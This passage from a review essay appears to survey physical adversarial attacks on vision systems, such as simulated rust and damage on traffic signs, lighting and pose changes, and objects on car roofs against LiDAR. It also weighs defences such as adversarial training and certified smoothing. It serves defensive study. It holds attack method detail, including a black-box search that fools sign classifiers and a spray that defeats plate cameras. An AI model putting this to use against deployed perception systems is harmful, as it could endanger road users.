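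An attacker can change the gloss of a surface, though only crudely. Gilmer and colleagues mention clear sprays sold to drivers who want to avoid camera fines. The spray is meant to overexpose a number plate in photographs so that neither software nor a person can read it. They suggest that a driver would prefer this to an adversarial plate that fools only the software, since a person may check the photograph. The spray requires no search and no knowledge of the network. Changing gloss is therefore a plausible way to hide something, but there is much less evidence that it can produce a chosen wrong answer.

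### Printed patterns

Texture is the easiest fine-grained change to produce. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes printing a repeating pattern on cloth and tailoring it into clothes. In *Tex3D*'s physical tests, textures that covered whole objects made robots fail 66.8% to 67.6% of the time, compared with 40.8% to 50.8% for flat printed patches.

Most studies of physical attacks test only a few viewpoints or distances, as *AdvScene* (2026) points out, so a pattern that works in a photograph may fail as a car drives past.

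An effective adversarial texture rarely arises by accident and often looks strange. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by making the pattern look like rust, cracks, dirt and faded paint on traffic signs.

They trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. It learned to describe damage with a list of numbers, called a style code, and to add the described damage to a clean sign. The attack starts with a random code s and tries new codes in the range

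s − α|s| to s + α|s|

where α sets how far each number can move. If a number in the code is 0.4 and α is 0.5, the search can try anything from 0.2 to 0.6. At each step it generates 30 damaged signs and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence. If none of them causes an error, α increases, from 0.1 up to 1.5 over 15 steps. The search uses only the classifier's confidence scores, so it doesn't need access to the weights.

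The table gives average error rates for eight classifiers on two collections of signs. The last column shows how natural the pictures looked to 32 people, who rated them from 1 to 5.

| Picture | 14 kinds of sign | 10 kinds of sign | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 10% | 4% | 4.17 |
| Laser beam | 70% | 60% | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 81% | 73% | 1.66 |
| Reflected light | 87% | 85% | not rated |
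| Simulated damage | 91% | 93% | 3.66 |

(The paper gives the first figure as 15%, but its results for the eight classifiers average 10%.)

The damage looked almost as natural as a real sign and caused the most errors. Although shadows fall on signs every day, people found the pictures from the shadow attack the least realistic of all, probably because the attack used simple geometric shapes.

Irshad and colleagues argue that their changes "emerge passively over time". That is true of damage in general, but not of the particular damage their search finds. A classifier with no special training still read 90.1% of signs with real damage correctly, so most real wear seems fairly harmless. They don't report how often random codes from their generator cause errors, which would have been a useful comparison. They also chose the upper limit on α to reach a success rate of about 98%, rather than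 to match the amount of damage signs normally have.

For the physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed a picture of a damaged 50 speed limit sign and photographed it with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The examples they show fooled the classifier. But printing a picture of rust is a texture attack, and nobody has shown that an attacker could scratch or corrode a metal sign precisely enough to get the same result. They acknowledge that they don't model bent metal or materials that look different as the light changes. Many real signs also have a reflective coating that wears off, so real damage could look quite different in headlights at night.

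Imitating wear and tear is still the most plausible kind of texture attack, because it needs only a printer and most people would ignore the result. But the evidence that wear causes errors without an attacker is weaker than the evidence for pose, since random changes of pose are enough to cause many errors.

### Why do most attacks alter texture?

More than half of the 28 works in Hull and colleagues' survey alter texture, while only 5 alter pose and 2 alter lighting. Some works alter more than one property, and four are not attacks.

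Effectiveness explains part of the difference, since Cui and colleagues' recoloured cones fooled a camera-based driving model more often than their reshaped ones. But changes to shape and texture both succeeded almost every time in Xiao and colleagues' tests with a fixed camera. Effectiveness can't explain the low count for pose, since turning an object takes little effort and often works.

Hull and colleagues say researchers focused on texture because the first adversarial examples were flat images. A texture is a flat image wrapped around an object, so researchers could keep most of their existing methods. Hull and colleagues say lighting has been studied less because suitable tools were lacking.

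How easily a change can be printed also matters. Covering a whole car is expensive, but an attacker can put a sticker on one door. Before printing a mesh, researchers have to make sure it has no holes or collapsed faces, which may take extra processing.

The counts are also affected by the survey's focus on work related to differentiable rendering, which suits texture well. Alcorn and colleagues found that pose attacks can work better without it, and people who shine torches or projectors at real objects may not need a renderer at all. A survey of all physical attacks would probably include more work on light. Even so, Hull and colleagues found that existing methods mostly vary the strength and position of lights, and neglect shadows, colour and the shapes of the lights.

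## Does training on altered shapes, lights and viewpoints make models robust?

Training on altered scenes makes a model much more robust to the same kind of alteration, at least in rendered images. Whether the benefit extends to new objects seems to depend on how many objects the model trained on. On ordinary photographs the gain is usually only a point or two.

### Training on the worst scene

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights W to lower its average loss on a fixed set of images. Adversarial training adds an attacker. With a renderer r in front of the network f_W, the aim is

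min over W of Σ_i max over X_i of L(f_W(r(X_i)), y_i)

X_i is the set of permitted scene parameters for object i, y_i is its correct label, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the lamp or camera position at which the current network does worst on the mug. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting picture, labelled "mug". The two steps alternate because a different lamp position or viewpoint is usually the worst one after the weights change.

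The label must still be correct after the scene is altered. If the search can turn off the lights, the network learns to label a black image as a mug. The search also takes a lot of compute and may miss the worst scene, so training protects only against the scenes it finds. Random scenes take far less compute, so it is useful to measure how much more robust a network becomes when trained on searched scenes instead of random ones.

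### Oranges under a projector

Liu and colleagues, who relit the T-shirt and the street sign, also tested adversarial lighting as training data. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and added 100 rendered pictures of oranges, about 0.2% of the total. They lit the oranges randomly in one version, and in another they searched for lights that fooled the current network, updating them in each of the 150 rounds of training. Late in training, fooling the network took drastic changes of light, and the search sometimes failed.

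The test used 500 photographs of real oranges, taken in a laboratory while a projector lit them with different patterns. The network trained only on CIFAR-100 classified 4.6% correctly. Adding randomly lit renders raised this to 40.4%, and adding adversarially lit ones raised it to 65.8%. These are averages over five trained networks, and all three versions remained about 77% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

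It's encouraging that renders this simple, with matt surfaces and no shadows, helped with real photographs. But the jump from 4.6% to 40.4% may have little to do with light. The renders also showed oranges on plain grey backgrounds, which may have looked more like the laboratory than the CIFAR-100 photographs did. Liu and colleagues don't report a version with 100 renders in ordinary light. The further rise to 65.8% is better evidence for the search, though the lighting changes also differed in size. Random changes were at most 0.5 per coefficient, while the search had a limit of 30 steps.

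Because every test photograph showed an orange, a network that labelled any round object in odd light "orange" would have scored 100%. The 77% accuracy shows that the networks didn't do this with ordinary photographs, but they might have done it in the laboratory. Testing them on apples under the same projector would have been a good check. Oranges also look much like one another and much the same from every side, so the result is weak evidence about buses or mugs. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

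### Why did training on 30 objects fail on new ones?

Alcorn and colleagues got less encouraging results from training on altered poses. They retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 pictures of each of their 30 objects, all in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. They tested it on random poses of the same objects and of seven new objects from the same classes. The table gives median error rates.

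| Errors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects, all errors | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| New objects, all errors | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Training objects, confidence above 70% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| New objects, confidence above 70% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network had learned to recognise 30 particular objects from almost any side, but it had learned little about how a bus or a van looks when turned.

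Alcorn and colleagues put the new pictures in 30 extra classes instead of adding them to the existing ones, and every picture had the same grey background. They suggest that the network used the background to separate renders from photographs. It would then have had to tell only 30 objects apart, and features unrelated to geometry may have been enough. For example, it could identify a school bus in any pose by one particular yellow, which wouldn't help with a bus of another colour. If the grey background narrowed the answer to 30 classes, random guessing would give an error rate of 96.7%, not much worse than 89.2%.

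The poses also came from a random search against a different network and stayed fixed during training, so this wasn't the full minimax procedure. But that can't be the main problem, because the network did well on new random poses of the objects it was trained on. Alcorn and colleagues thought training on many more objects might help, but they knew of no public collection that was large and realistic enough.

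### Fifteen regions of bad viewpoints

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and kept one for testing. They used ViewFool's objective for the inner maximization, the step that searches for adversarial viewpoints, but replaced its single region of viewpoints with a mixture of up to 15 regions per object. Training against a single region could fix the model's weakness there and leave its weaknesses at other viewpoints.

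The searched viewpoints tended to become less varied as training went on, so the method draws a viewpoint from another object of the same class half the time. This is reasonable because objects of the same class are vulnerable from similar viewpoints, as Ruan and colleagues show for several sofas. To save time, they search viewpoints for every object only at the start, then update a random selection of objects from each class in later rounds. Training uses one rendered picture for every 32 photographs.

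*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the extended version of the paper, compares this method with simpler ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on bad viewpoints found by the mixture search.

| Views added to training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
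| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Searched, one region | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| Searched, mixture | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Training on random views alone produced about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of ViT-B/16's. Searching for bad views added a lot more. Using a mixture of regions was only about a point better than using a single region, though its advantage was three to five points against the older single-region attack. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

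This result differs sharply from Alcorn and colleagues' result. Using nine objects per class probably made it harder to rely on one object's paint, and the renders shared their labels with the photographs. The networks also differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

The gains on real images were much smaller. On videos of everyday objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99.1% for mugs, from 38.8% to 39.8% for chairs and from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with many unusual poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. The gain was larger on MIRO, which shows objects from all around, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. Most real photographs show ordinary viewpoints, which leaves less for this training to fix. Some of what the network learned may also apply only to rendered images.

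The most impressive figure is the rise in Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet-V+ from 24% to 79%. It is less informative than it looks because the test uses pictures of the same 1,000 objects, most of which the network had trained on.

### What does the certificate guarantee?

The extended paper also gives a mathematical guarantee, for what it calls a smoothed classifier. This takes a viewpoint, scatters many others randomly around it, classifies the view from each and averages the answers. If the correct label has an average probability p_A above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every shift in viewpoint smaller than

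σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. After a small shift, the old and new clouds of viewpoints still mostly overlap, so the average can't change abruptly. With the paper's σ of 0.1, a p_A of 0.84 gives a radius of 0.10, and a p_A of 0.93 gives 0.15.

Within a radius of 0.1, the camera can move about 18 degrees around the object if nothing else changes, but only about 7 degrees if all six camera parameters change by the same fraction of their ranges. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 and its certified accuracy on the test objects from 41% to 77%.

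For each object, the guarantee is based on 1,000 sampled views and has a 0.1% chance of failing. It covers rendered views near one ordinary starting viewpoint, not changes in lighting or shape. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to render the object from many nearby viewpoints. A car can't do that with an unfamiliar object it has just photographed, so the guarantee is more useful for comparing networks than for protecting one on the road.

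### Vision-language models

Adversarial training is hard to apply to larger models. Ruan and colleagues estimate in *Omniview-Tuning* that adversarially training ResNet-50 on only 1,000 objects takes about 400 GPU hours. They also worry that adversarial training would reduce the general abilities that make models such as CLIP useful.

They instead collected 4.6 million pictures of about 100,000 objects, partly rendered and partly from videos, and used another model to write the captions. That model often misnamed objects seen from odd angles, so they gave it the correct category first. During training, their method finds the views of an object whose CLIP representations are furthest from the rest and pulls them closer to the others. This resembles the minimax procedure, but it searches only existing pictures for the worst views. Most of CLIP's weights stay fixed, and training updates a small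 set of added weights.

Retraining three sizes of CLIP raised their accuracy on tests of unusual viewpoints by 9 to 10 points on average. One of these tests, ImageNet-V+, uses objects from a collection that also supplied training pictures, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. LLaVA also performed better on unusual viewpoints when it used the retrained CLIP as its image encoder. CLIP's accuracy on tests of other changes, such as sketches, fell by 2.6 points for the smallest model and 0.2 for the largest.

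More varied training data may improve robustness even without a search for adversarial changes. On ImageNet-V+, a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 38%, while an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored 12%. The comparison favors CLIP because the test was built to fool the ImageNet-trained model.

### Random objects on car roofs

Random alterations provided nearly all the benefit of Tu and colleagues' defence for LiDAR. They retrained the detector PIXOR with a randomly shaped object on the roof of one car in each scene. In a stronger version, they updated the object's shape after every training step to fool the detector, and started again from a new random shape every 30 steps. They then designed new adversarial objects against each retrained detector, which is a much fairer test than reusing the old ones. The table shows how often the attack hid the car.

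| Object on the roof | Original detector | Random objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The detector's average precision on ordinary scenes stayed between 74% and 75%. Random shapes probably helped so much because the original training data contained hardly any cars with objects on their roofs. This fits the later finding that even a plain sphere on the roof can impair some detectors. But the attacker always put one object in the same place, so the results don't show how the retrained detector would handle an object beside the car or on its bonnet.

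### Does distorting photographs help?

Distorting ordinary photographs is easier than rendering new scenes, but it does little to help models handle unfamiliar shapes and poses. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real images of ten kinds of object that differed from the training images mainly in one respect, such as shape, pose or weather. They tested several strong forms of augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. AugMix, for example, blends a photograph with heavily distorted versions of itself. The table shows scores without and with augmentation, using a related method called PixMix for the first two tasks and AugMix for the third.

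| What was unfamiliar | Naming the object | Detecting it | Estimating its pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 68.7 → 69.0 | 34.9 → 37.4 | 43.5 → 44.1 |
| Pose | 76.1 → 76.0 | 30.4 → 32.4 | 45.2 → 44.8 |
| Texture | 67.6 → 67.9 | 34.6 → 38.0 | 51.4 → 56.7 |
| Weather | 71.5 → 75.6 | 28.3 → 34.7 | 49.5 → 55.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps models handle changes in appearance but can make changes in shape and pose harder for them to handle. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. With these methods, scores for unfamiliar shapes and poses barely changed in two tasks and rose by about two points in detection. Still, their explanation that the distortions mostly change an object's appearance, not its geometry, is sensible.

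### Fitting a scene to the picture

Another proposed defence changes how the model recognises objects. In analysis by synthesis, the program tries to reconstruct the scene behind a picture I. For each class c it has a 3D model, and it chooses

the class c with the smallest min over X of distance(I, r_c(X))

To classify a photograph of a mug by rendering, a system would turn, move and light a 3D model of a mug until the render matched the photograph as well as possible, then do the same with a bucket and choose the object that matched better. Practical versions often compare a neural network's features instead of pixels, so the 3D model doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the paint.

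Zhao and colleagues' tests provide some support. NeMo, which represents an object's 3D geometry explicitly, estimated poses to within 30 degrees in 56.9% of images with unfamiliar poses, compared with 45.2% for a ResNet-50. With unfamiliar shapes, the figures were 51.7% and 43.5%. The two models were nearly equal for unfamiliar textures and weather. RCNet, which uses a similar approach to find both class and pose, got both right in 50.2% of images with unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 15.5% for a ResNet-50.

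These tests used naturally unusual images, not attacks. Zeng and colleagues had proposed re-rendering as a defence because it mostly removed their pixel attacks, but a lamp or viewpoint that fools a classifier is part of the scene, so an accurate reconstruction would reproduce it. An ordinary classifier would then probably make the same mistake again. The program could avoid this by re-rendering the fitted mug in ordinary light from an ordinary viewpoint before classifying it. A dented mug would keep its dents unless the program allowed only typical shapes, and an attacker who knew the method could look for scenes that the program fits incorrectly.
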